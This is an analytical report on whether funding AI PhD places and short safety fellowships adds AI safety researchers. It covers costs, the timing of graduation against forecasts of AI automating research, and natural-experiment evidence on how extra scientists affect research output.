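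Many people do both a short programme and a PhD, so it would be a mistake to conclude that short programmes should replace PhDs. In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a PhD and 40% had at most a master's degree. MATS found that 48% of participants in its winter 2023–24 programme were studying for a degree. One alumnus had gone back to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was about to join Anthropic and had paused a PhD to do so. A short programme may help a student on a general PhD place find a safety topic, but it can also lead students to leave university before they finish.

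AI companies also run short programmes. Anthropic's lasts four months and doesn't require a PhD. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full time on safety, and that many more do safety work elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and is too recent to have results.

### The safety share of targeted places

In the hypothetical scheme of 100 targeted places, 33 of the 60 additional PhDs (55%) became safety researchers. The records give a rough idea of whether that share is realistic.

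The low estimate uses the first cohort of the King's and Imperial centre, where six of 11 students had a project close to safety. If 73% of them stay in research, as in the Taulbee data on AI graduates, and keep to the same subject, the safety share is about 40%. In a stricter scheme like the Buterin fellowship, nearly everyone might write a safety thesis. If four in five graduates then continued, close to the 78% in the MATS survey, the share would be about 80%. This figure is optimistic because the MATS rate comes from people who chose to answer a survey.

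So a safety share of 40–80% seems reasonable for targeted places, compared with 2–6% for general places. With 60 additional PhDs, targeted places would add 24 to 48 safety researchers, and general places one to four. Targeted places would still add more if the estimate of 60 were far too high. If the objection about good candidates is mostly right and 100 targeted places produce only 20 additional PhDs, the scheme would add 8 to 16 safety researchers, plus anyone it persuades to switch from another subject.

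Like the earlier ranges, though, these records cover everyone who held a place, not only the additional PhDs. A student who would have written a safety thesis anyway improves the scheme's record without adding anyone to the field, and a scheme that selects for commitment to safety will choose many such students.

### Cost per safety researcher

The 2020 class of Open Philanthropy fellows is the easiest doctoral example to cost. The award was $2.3 million for ten people, and at least three went into safety. The number is probably higher, so the table uses 30% as the low estimate of the share who did and a guess of 70% as the high estimate.

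Anthropic's programme is the example of a short fellowship here because MATS doesn't publish a full cost per person. Business Today reports a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, or a little more than 17 weeks, the stipend comes to about $67,000 and the computing to $60,000. The low estimate of the share of fellows who went into safety work is 35%, which counts only those who joined Anthropic's safety staff. The high estimate is 70%, which assumes that as many again found safety jobs elsewhere.

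| | Open Philanthropy, class of 2020 | Anthropic's fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per fellow | $230,000 | $127,000 |
| Share in safety | 30% to 70% | 35% to 70% |
| Cost per safety researcher | $330,000 to $770,000 | $180,000 to $360,000 |

The short programme appears to cost about half as much. Neither figure includes the supervisors' or mentors' time, offices, or the staff who run the scheme. More importantly, Anthropic's fellows arrived with training that somebody else had paid for. If a third of them had also done a PhD that cost $230,000, the total would rise to about $204,000 per fellow, and to between $290,000 and $580,000 per safety researcher, which overlaps with most of the doctoral range. Paying for only the last four months is still good value for a foundation, as long as universities keep paying for the earlier training.

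These are also costs per researcher who ended up in safety, not per researcher the scheme added. If half of the people in either column would have done safety research without the scheme, the cost per added researcher is twice as high. Several funders could also each count the same person as a whole researcher. In an informal check of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, 21.5% of people had done at least one other fellowship.

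### Selection or training

Without a comparison group, the success of a scheme's alumni doesn't show whether the scheme trained them well or picked people who would have succeeded anyway. MATS, for example, made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. A group chosen that carefully would probably do well even without the training.

Alumni give mixed evidence about how much difference MATS makes. In the 2024 survey, 78% said one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. But when MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done instead, 24% named alignment research without a mentor and 13% named alignment research with one. They could choose several answers, so up to 37% might have been doing alignment research that winter without MATS. In a 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their skills and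 30 said it had strengthened their CVs. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only affect which of two equally good applicants gets a job.

The stipend seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for a programme lasting a few months. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without one, and 72% rated the mentoring either the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained. Few people could do a five-year PhD without a stipend, so the first finding doesn't carry over to doctoral places. But the survey does suggest that a scholarship is more valuable if it leads the student to a good safety supervisor than if it only provides money.

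A better test would cost little, because the funders already have the applicants' names. Mentors at MATS rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. Comparing people who barely got an offer with people who barely missed one would remove much of the difference in ability, and public profiles would show where both groups work two years later. Open Philanthropy could make the same comparison using the more than 1,100 people it turned down for its first four classes, though with five to ten fellows a year, only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance.

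## How long new places take to have an effect

New places, whether general or targeted, would add almost no fully trained safety researchers before the early 2030s. Many of the people who build AI expect it to be doing most of their work by then, so a funder needs to know when the graduates would arrive as well as how many there would be.

### A timeline for money committed in December 2026

American departments usually close applications for the following autumn in December or early January and make offers by April. A funder that commits money in December 2026 can still pay for students who start in autumn 2027, but only by giving it directly to departments that are already choosing applicants. A new fellowship with its own competition would more likely start in 2028, which would delay every later date in this table by a year.

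| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and offers | December 2026 to April 2027 | Winter and spring 2027 |
| PhD starts | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2027 |
| Mostly research from | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2027 |
| First substantial paper | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Graduation | 2032 or 2033 | 2031 |
| Three years into a job | 2035 or 2036 | 2034 |

The graduation dates are based on a PhD taking four years in the UK and five to six in the US, close to the figures in Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). The dates for first papers are guesses that allow time for the classes US students take, and some students will publish sooner.

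A department that has to hire a supervisor first will take longer still. The Computing Research Association found that the number of tenure-track staff fell at every rank in 2025 in the departments it follows over time, with assistant professors down 6.6%. Departments expected to hire more assistant professors the next year, but a new professor needs time to set up a research group.

A funder who wants results sooner could pay for students who are already partway through their PhDs. Miller and Smith describe American students who lost their grants, had to abandon a thesis or find a new adviser, and in some cases fell more than a year behind. Universities often support these students with temporary funding, and the students fill places that would otherwise have gone to new ones. Funding one of these students in the fourth year could produce a graduate by 2029 and might also free a place for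 a new student.

Students also do useful research before they graduate. They write papers, run experiments for their supervisor's projects and sometimes interest other students in their subject. The critical survey of RLHF by three Buterin fellows is an example from safety research. But most people do far more research after the PhD than during it, which matters if AI might soon make that later work irrelevant.

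### Fewer students starting, more graduating

The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey shows how long the delay is in practice. At the 63 departments that answered every year from 2020 to 2025, the number of new computer science PhD students peaked at 1,714 in 2021, dipped in 2022 and recovered to about 1,700 by 2024. It then fell 15% to 1,446 in 2025, even though applications had risen 78% since 2022. Meanwhile, the same departments awarded 897 computer science doctorates in 2020, 1,164 in 2024 and a record 1,351 in 2025.

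The number of PhDs awarded can rise while the number of new students falls, because the people graduating now applied years ago. If a PhD takes five to six years, each intake should graduate roughly as follows.

| Autumn intake | New students | Most graduate in |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 1,230 | 2025 and 2026 |
| 2021 | 1,714 | 2026 and 2027 |
| 2024 | about 1,700 | 2029 and 2030 |
| 2025 | 1,446 | 2030 and 2031 |

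The Computing Research Association thinks the number of degrees may be at or near its peak. Based on the table, one or two higher years could still follow, since most of the record 2021 intake probably hasn't graduated yet. Departments that gave a forecast expected to award an average of 23.3 computing PhDs in the following year, while those that reported degrees for 2025 awarded an average of 20.2. But these aren't the same departments, and larger ones may be more likely to make forecasts.

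The table is only a rough guide to the dates, because its counts aren't fully consistent. The 2025 graduates outnumber the whole 2020 intake, so some must have started in other years, perhaps because they finished in four years or were delayed by the pandemic. Total enrolment also rose by about 480 in 2025, although new students outnumbered graduates by only 95, even before subtracting dropouts. This may be because departments don't count master's students who move into the PhD as new.

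By the early 2030s, the number of graduates should be falling. Admissions across all subjects fell by another 15% for autumn 2026, which universities blame mainly on insecure federal funding. If computing followed the same pattern, even fewer people will graduate in 2031 and 2032. Students who start on new places in 2027 would graduate just after that. A government could therefore pay for several hundred extra PhDs, see every one of them completed, and still see the total fall. To judge the scheme, it would have to compare the total with what it would have been without the money.

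### What forecasters expect before 2033

A student who started a PhD in autumn 2020 was just over two years into it when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forecasters disagree about how much will change during the PhD of a student who starts in 2027.

The longest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25%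 chance of it happening by 2039 and 50% by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance before a 2033 graduation should be lower. But the panel may be too cautious about the near future. It also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert takes. All three groups in the survey, including the general public, gave medians of three to four hours. While the survey was still open, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a result of three hours and six minutes for an Anthropic model.

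Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 of them, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults many of the same questions. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that nine in ten staff expected AI to carry out a research study by itself by 2027, when the first students on the new places will have only just arrived. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, the median employee thought AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030.

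Staff work with unreleased models, so they may know something the panel doesn't. They also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations of AI. Access to those models can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do. About a quarter of each thought AI could design, run and publish a study as well as a qualified professional.

Newer evidence gives the staff's view some support. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and attributed most of the recent acceleration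 to the use of AI in research. Overall, it estimated that the pace of progress had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which AI leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The 2027 intake would still be in its first year then. Todd's extrapolation assumes that no new obstacle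 appears, and companies miss targets, but a funder has reason to take these dates seriously because they come from people who know the technology.

The forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A funder might want to be able to stop a five-year scheme if the forecast dates move earlier, but this would reduce the number of PhDs, because universities admit fewer students when they aren't sure the money will last.

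### How to discount work that may arrive too late

At some point, adding one more human researcher may no longer affect how things turn out, either because AI systems do the research or because the outcome is already settled. If the chance that this happens before a student graduates is p, the expected value of the student's work after the PhD is multiplied by (1 − p).

The next table applies this to 100 general places. It assumes they produce 60 additional PhDs, of whom 4% become safety researchers and 45% become capabilities researchers, or 2.4 and 27 people. The table uses a p of 10% as a guess for someone who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and 70% for someone who agrees with Anthropic's staff. The last two columns give the net effect in safety researchers, using two invented exchange rates.

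| p | Safety researchers in time | Capabilities researchers in time | Net effect if 20 capabilities researchers cancel one safety researcher | Net effect if 5 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 27 | +1.05 | −3.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 24 | +0.95 | −2.7 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 8 | +0.32 | −0.9 |

A high p makes a scheme's benefit or harm smaller, but doesn't turn one into the other. If AI is coming soon, someone who opposes general places because they speed up AI should worry less about them, and someone who supports them because they produce safety researchers should be less enthusiastic.

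This calculation leaves out research during the PhD, which matters more the sooner decisive AI is likely to arrive. Suppose a student does research in the last four years of a six-year PhD and then for another 30 years. The PhD accounts for 12% of those research years. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that decisive AI arrives, if it hasn't already, and count only the years that end before it does. The student can expect about 2.5 useful research years during the PhD and 4.6 afterwards, which raises the PhD's share to 35%. A funder who expects AI to advance quickly should therefore care more about what students work on during their PhDs and how soon they can begin.

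If work during the PhD and work after it have opposite effects, whether a scheme does good or harm can depend on p. For example, a scheme's students might write safety theses but mostly join capabilities teams when they graduate. If the theses are worth +1 and the later careers −3, the net effect is 1 − 3 × (1 − p), which is negative when p is below two-thirds and positive when it is above. A scheme that trains students on capabilities projects and later moves them into safety could instead do harm when p is high.

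The net effect can also turn negative if safety researchers take longer than capabilities researchers to become useful. A recruit from outside the field may need six months or more of extra training, while a capabilities graduate may be able to continue much the same work at a company. If 12 capabilities researchers cancel out one safety researcher, the scheme in the table starts with a small positive effect of 2.4 − 2.25 = +0.15. If half of the capabilities work arrives in time but only 45% of the safety work does, the effect becomes 1.08 − 1.125 = −0.045. Such a small difference in timing matters only when the two effects already nearly cancel.

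The exchange rate may also depend on the date. Graduates arrive in time only if AI develops relatively slowly, so a funder should use the exchange rate for those slower futures. Speeding up AI may do less harm in those futures because safety researchers have longer to work, but an extra safety researcher may also add less for the same reason. It's hard to say which of these effects matters more.

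A place costs the same however low p is. Open Philanthropy's 2020 class cost an estimated $330,000 to $770,000 per safety researcher. If p is 50% and only work after the PhD counts, the cost per researcher who arrives in time doubles to between $660,000 and $1.54 million. The estimate for Anthropic's four-month fellowship, $180,000 to $360,000, would hardly change. Short timelines are therefore a stronger argument for choosing short programmes over PhDs than for the view that PhD places do harm.

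### What a PhD is worth if AI does research

AI could also change the value of a graduate's work well before AI becomes decisive. Google DeepMind seemed to give two different accounts of how much AI was already helping AI research. In October 2026, its report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

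The two accounts may be compatible. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), gives more detail from the October report. DeepMind's internal index of model quality had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from the data whether there was a useful speed-up or none. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after further model releases, and he had an obvious interest in making Google's progress look good.

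Either way, people still did much of the work. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed human edits. People were also essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

One reading is that AI makes trained judgement scarcer and more valuable. If agents can run ten experiments in the time one used to take, somebody has to choose ten experiments worth running and notice which results are wrong. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close checking. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra,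 which OpenAI released in September. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This reading favours doctoral places, since a good PhD trains that judgement.

Alternatively, AI may be replacing junior researchers before they can develop that judgement. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Total technical hiring still grew, and the company tripled in size in a year. The fall in junior hiring may not apply to new PhD graduates, whom Anthropic might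 not class as junior. Managers there now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on specific technical skills, which might favour PhD graduates over people straight from a bachelor's degree.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly agents are becoming able to do research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software. The median OpenAI researcher surveyed said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months.

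Even the human lead in ideas may be shrinking. Some pretraining researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. The first reading describes late 2026 fairly well, but someone who starts a PhD in 2027 needs it to still be true in 2032 or 2033. That is likely if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, but unlikely if Anthropic's staff are.

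If agents make each researcher more productive without replacing anyone, they increase both the safety effect and the capabilities effect of a new place. The balance changes only if agents help one kind of work more than the other. METR's estimate that progress has doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and much capabilities research has a clear target, such as a higher benchmark score. Safety researchers often have to decide first what would count as a good result, so agents may help them less at the beginning.

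Companies can also increase safety work much faster than universities. OpenAI's documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because it hired new people and partly because existing researchers changed subject. If a university had received money for a new PhD place that January, the student could have started that autumn at the earliest. General PhD places may therefore help safety most by producing researchers who can switch to safety work when a company or government suddenly wants more of it, but only if they graduate in time.

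Students can use agents too, which might bring their first useful papers forward by a year or more, but they will have much less access than researchers at companies like OpenAI. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. An average American graduate researcher's annual pay, about $36,000, would cover 15 days of that use. Agents may also take over the routine experiments that students have traditionally learned from, which would give professors less reason to take on students. Funders could respond by paying for computing as well as stipends, and by choosing supervisors who still give students time to learn from their own mistakes.

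## Natural experiments on whether more scientists produce more science

An additional AI PhD speeds up AI only if the field achieves more than it would have without that person. Counting PhDs and discoveries can't show whether it does, because other things can increase both. American universities gave nearly three times as many doctorates to foreign students in 1993 as in 1980, according to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, and the number of scientific papers also rose. But talented professors and good equipment attract students and also lead to papers, so the papers might have appeared without the extra students. In AI, each striking result attracts more students and money, so PhDs and discoveries would increase together even if the new students contributed nothing.

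Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the number of scientists for reasons unrelated to how well their research is going. Suppose two departments have 40 doctoral students each, and only one has a history of taking students from China. When China lets more students go abroad, that department gains six students and publishes eight more papers a year. The other gains one student and publishes three more. Anything else that helped American science that year should have helped both departments, so the difference of five students probably explains the difference of five papers. (The numbers are invented.)

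### Doctoral students and their departments' papers

In *Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012) made this comparison for 2,300 departments, covering 23 fields of science and engineering at 100 American universities from 1973 to 1998, and counted over three million papers. For foreign students, the outside events were changes in home countries' incomes, restrictions on studying in the US, and changes in how many students went to other countries instead. For American students, they used unemployment, presumably because people are more likely to start a PhD when jobs are scarce.

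China is the clearest case. It partly lifted its restrictions on studying abroad in 1981 and lifted the rest in 1984. In an earlier version of the paper, Stuen and colleagues (2010) show that the University of Texas then gained many more Chinese students than the University of California at San Diego, and that electrical engineering gained more than biochemistry. Another event in the US could bias this method's results only if it helped the same departments at the same time.

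Each additional foreign student added 0.97 papers a year during the PhD, and those papers received 33.4 citations. Each additional American student added 0.84 papers a year, which received 45.3 citations. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The average department had about 47 students and published 44 papers a year. By these estimates, 10% more students would lead to roughly 9 or 10% more papers. That seems too high, because papers also depend on professors and equipment, which had not grown by 10%. Some of the papers attributed to the extra students may be other people's work. When China opened up, for example, the same departments may also have gained Chinese postdocs and visiting researchers.

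The estimate also depends on which events the economists use. In the 2010 version, they estimated that an additional foreign student added about 0.5 papers a year using all the events, but 1.7 using only a few, mainly bans on studying abroad. A simple comparison that ignored outside events gave 0.15. It is fairly clear that doctoral students add papers, but "about one a year" is a rough figure.

Stuen and colleagues also found that some types of student published more than others. Some events, such as a rise in incomes at home, mostly bring students who can now afford to go. Others, such as the end of a travel ban, affect rich and poor alike, and the students who came because of these events published about twice as much. This is mildly encouraging for funded places, since a university that doesn't need its students to pay can choose them on ability.

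### Soviet mathematicians in America

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) provides the most discouraging evidence. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades and specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with Soviet competition in mind.

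After the Soviet Union collapsed, 336 established Soviet mathematicians moved to the US, which had about 29,000 active mathematicians. The newcomers published an average of 27 papers between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. In the subjects where Soviet mathematicians were most concentrated, the newcomers soon wrote about 12% of the papers published in the US.

Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of subjects. They estimate that someone whose work matched it perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over those 17 years than someone whose work was unrelated to it. This gap is a third of the average American's output, but few people came close to a perfect match, so most lost much less.

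To find out how total output changed, Borjas and Doran predicted how much the Americans would have published if the Soviets had not come. For the 1990s, they extrapolated from each person's record before 1992. For the longer period, they used data from before and after the Soviet collapse and removed the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet research.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
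|---|---|---|
| Americans, predicted without the Soviets | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Americans, actual | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Soviet émigrés in the US | 371 | 432 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |
| Difference from prediction | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the newcomers mostly filled a gap left by Americans who published less. The evidence is much stronger for the 1990s. If the émigrés had displaced nobody, the total should have been 371 papers above the prediction, which is outside the margin of error. For the longer period, the margin of error runs from roughly −40 to +610, so the data fit both complete displacement and none. Total citations rose slightly, but that could also be chance.

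### Why a fixed number of posts matters

When the number of research jobs is fixed, a newcomer who gets one keeps somebody else out of it. If the newcomer writes three papers a year and the other person would have written two, the field gains only one paper a year. It gains a little more if the displaced person keeps publishing from a worse job.

American mathematics was close to this in the early 1990s. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, mathematics departments that award PhDs increased their full-time staff with doctorates only from 6,008 to 6,147, and the leading departments shrank. Harvard's president and its mathematics chair asked 54 foundations for money to help bring in Soviet mathematicians, and all 54 refused.

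Younger mathematicians suffered most. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, while people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new faculty jobs. Americans in the subjects Soviet mathematicians worked on most became more likely to stop publishing, especially those with less than ten years' experience. Those who changed jobs after their university hired an émigré tended to move to much weaker departments.

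Mathematicians compete for limited space in journals and limited attention from colleagues, as well as for limited jobs. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had arrived, and also where mathematicians published more in international journals. The second effect could occur even in a country that had hired no Soviets. Working with the newcomers helped, since Americans with a high overlap who wrote papers with an émigré didn't produce less of their most highly cited work, though they didn't produce more of it either.

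### How both results can hold

Stuen and colleagues compared departments, so they could not measure how much students in one department reduced another's output. If a group in Texas takes a journal slot or a grant from a group in Ohio, their method counts the gain in Texas but not the loss in Ohio. Borjas and Doran looked at the national total, which includes such losses.

Students and established scientists also need different things. A doctoral student needs a stipend and a supervisor, whereas an experienced mathematician needs a permanent job. In a laboratory, the student provides labour that the supervisor would otherwise lack, but the mathematician brings little that a department can't get from another mathematician. Stuen and colleagues counted papers only during the PhD, before the students competed for permanent jobs. The same person could therefore add nearly a paper a year as a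 student and much less afterwards, especially in a field with as few permanent jobs as the American life sciences had in the 1990s.

A funder can thus be more confident about the research that extra students do during the PhD than about what they add later.

### AI professors who left for companies

The closest natural experiment in AI comes from universities losing professors rather than gaining students. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) identifies 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018.

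Gofman and Jin then studied 504 students who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups. For each university, they calculated the average yearly share of AI professors who left four to six years before the students graduated. When the share of tenured professors leaving was about 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, nearly 5% fewer AI founders graduated, and their start-ups raised 20% less early funding. The effects were largest for founders with master's degrees and PhDs, and at universities that lost experts in deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

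The most likely explanation is that the students learned less. The effect was strongest for professors who left before the students arrived, and weaker for those who left while the students were there and could already have taught them something. If the cause were professors hiring their best students, recent departures should have had the larger effect. A fall in the quality of new students is unlikely, because the universities continued to attract winners of prestigious PhD fellowships. A general decline at these universities is also unlikely, because start-ups in other kinds of software did not suffer.

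The size of the effect is harder to believe. The average university had only seven AI professors, so losing one tenured professor in three years raises the yearly rate by nearly 5 percentage points, four times the change behind the 20% estimate. The same formula would imply that this one loss cuts funding by about 60%. Founders were also rare, at fewer than one per university per year, so a few successful companies could change the results considerably.

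Start-ups are also a poor measure of AI progress. A professor who moved to Google still did research, and may have achieved more there with better computers. Gofman and Jin measured what the students lost without estimating what the companies gained. Their study is more useful as evidence that supervisors matter. The Soviet data also support this, because American students with a Soviet supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Both results strengthen the case for funding professors as well as students.

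### How far the results carry over to AI

The Soviet newcomers added so little mainly because the number of posts was fixed, but the number of AI jobs has grown. *Position* (2025), a critique of AI's conference system, finds that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled in a decade. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) reports that nearly half of the American computer science professors of Chinese descent newly appointed in 2024 worked on AI. Companies have grown even faster. An extra AI PhD is therefore less likely to push somebody out of research than a Soviet mathematician was in 1992, and the effect on progress should be larger.

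But fast hiring doesn't mean each PhD adds a researcher. If a company would otherwise have hired someone without an AI doctorate, the extra PhD adds only the difference between what the two people would produce, as when the number of posts is fixed.

Computing power can limit research just as jobs can. If a company's chips are already busy, a new researcher can run a large experiment only by delaying somebody else's. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that even top universities have far less computing power. Most of the students in the study by Stuen and colleagues worked in fields where one more person could do useful work with a department's existing equipment, but a student often can't train a large language model at a university. This limit reduces the effect of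 additional researchers on AI progress, except when they find ways to train models with less computing power, which let everyone else do more with the chips they have.

Crowding probably reduces the effect too. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), AI research, especially in companies, increasingly concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods. The Americans who lost most after 1992 worked on the same subjects as the newcomers, so graduates who all join the most popular area of AI will add less than those who spread out. AI researchers also have more papers than they can read, so one more may add very little progress. *Position* puts output at more than 4.5 papers a year per AI faculty member, over twice the rate in other areas of computer science.

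Stuen and colleagues expected doctoral students to remain essential to research unless the way people do research changed a great deal. If AI agents change it that much, the estimate of one paper a year may not hold for students who start in 2027.

An additional AI PhD therefore probably adds more research than a Soviet mathematician did in the 1990s, but total research probably grows by a smaller percentage than the number of researchers. None of these studies gives a figure for AI.

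Displacement also affects the balance between safety and capabilities. In the earlier example, 60 additional PhDs from general places included 2.4 safety researchers and 27 capabilities researchers. In the table, I assume that some of them take jobs from people who would have done 80% as much, and that the displaced people leave research. The percentages are invented.

| Share who displace someone in safety | Share who displace someone in capabilities | Net safety researchers | Net capabilities researchers | Capabilities per safety researcher |
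|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 16 | 11 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.7 | 21 | 31 |
| 30% | 90% | 1.8 | 7.6 | 4 |

For new graduates, the second row seems more realistic than the third, because safety organisations already have more junior applicants than they can supervise. The ratio gets even worse if a displaced applicant takes a capabilities job instead of leaving research. For graduates who become research leads, the third row is more plausible, because they can create jobs by supervising others. A funder who pays for many new safety PhDs should therefore consider paying for some of the graduates' first jobs too.

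## Models and estimates of how much extra researchers speed AI

The natural experiments don't provide an estimate for AI, but a formula from growth economics can. It requires choosing values for crowding, researchers' share of the work and the size of the field, and the evidence on all three is limited.

### The research production function

A production function is a formula that gives a process's output from its inputs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a simple one for research, in which a technology's growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the tendency of computer chips to double in density about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than an eighteenth as much.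 Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline in every other area they studied.

Economists who apply the formula to AI usually separate two reasons why extra researchers might add less than expected. One common version, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. A is the quality of the technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, A doubles. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

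The power λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, for example because several teams try the same idea. With λ at 0.3, 10% more researchers make progress about 3% faster (1.1^0.3 ≈ 1.03), and twice as many make it 23% faster. With λ at 0.75, the same increases make progress 7% and 68% faster.

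The power β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Extra researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, leaving harder ones for everyone. A permanent increase in the number of researchers therefore speeds up progress at first, but the speedup fades until the field returns to its old pace, slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

In AI, that lead would be short because research is already growing so fast. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, which combines people and computing power, has roughly tripled each year. At that rate it grows by 1% in a little over three days, so a permanent 1% increase in effort would eventually leave the field only about three days ahead of where it would have been.

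### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if a company can make up for having less of one by using more of the other. For instance, researchers with few chips might choose their experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. Researchers and computing power are complements if each is of little use without the other, as when new researchers have to wait for chips that are already in use.

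Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write this as:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

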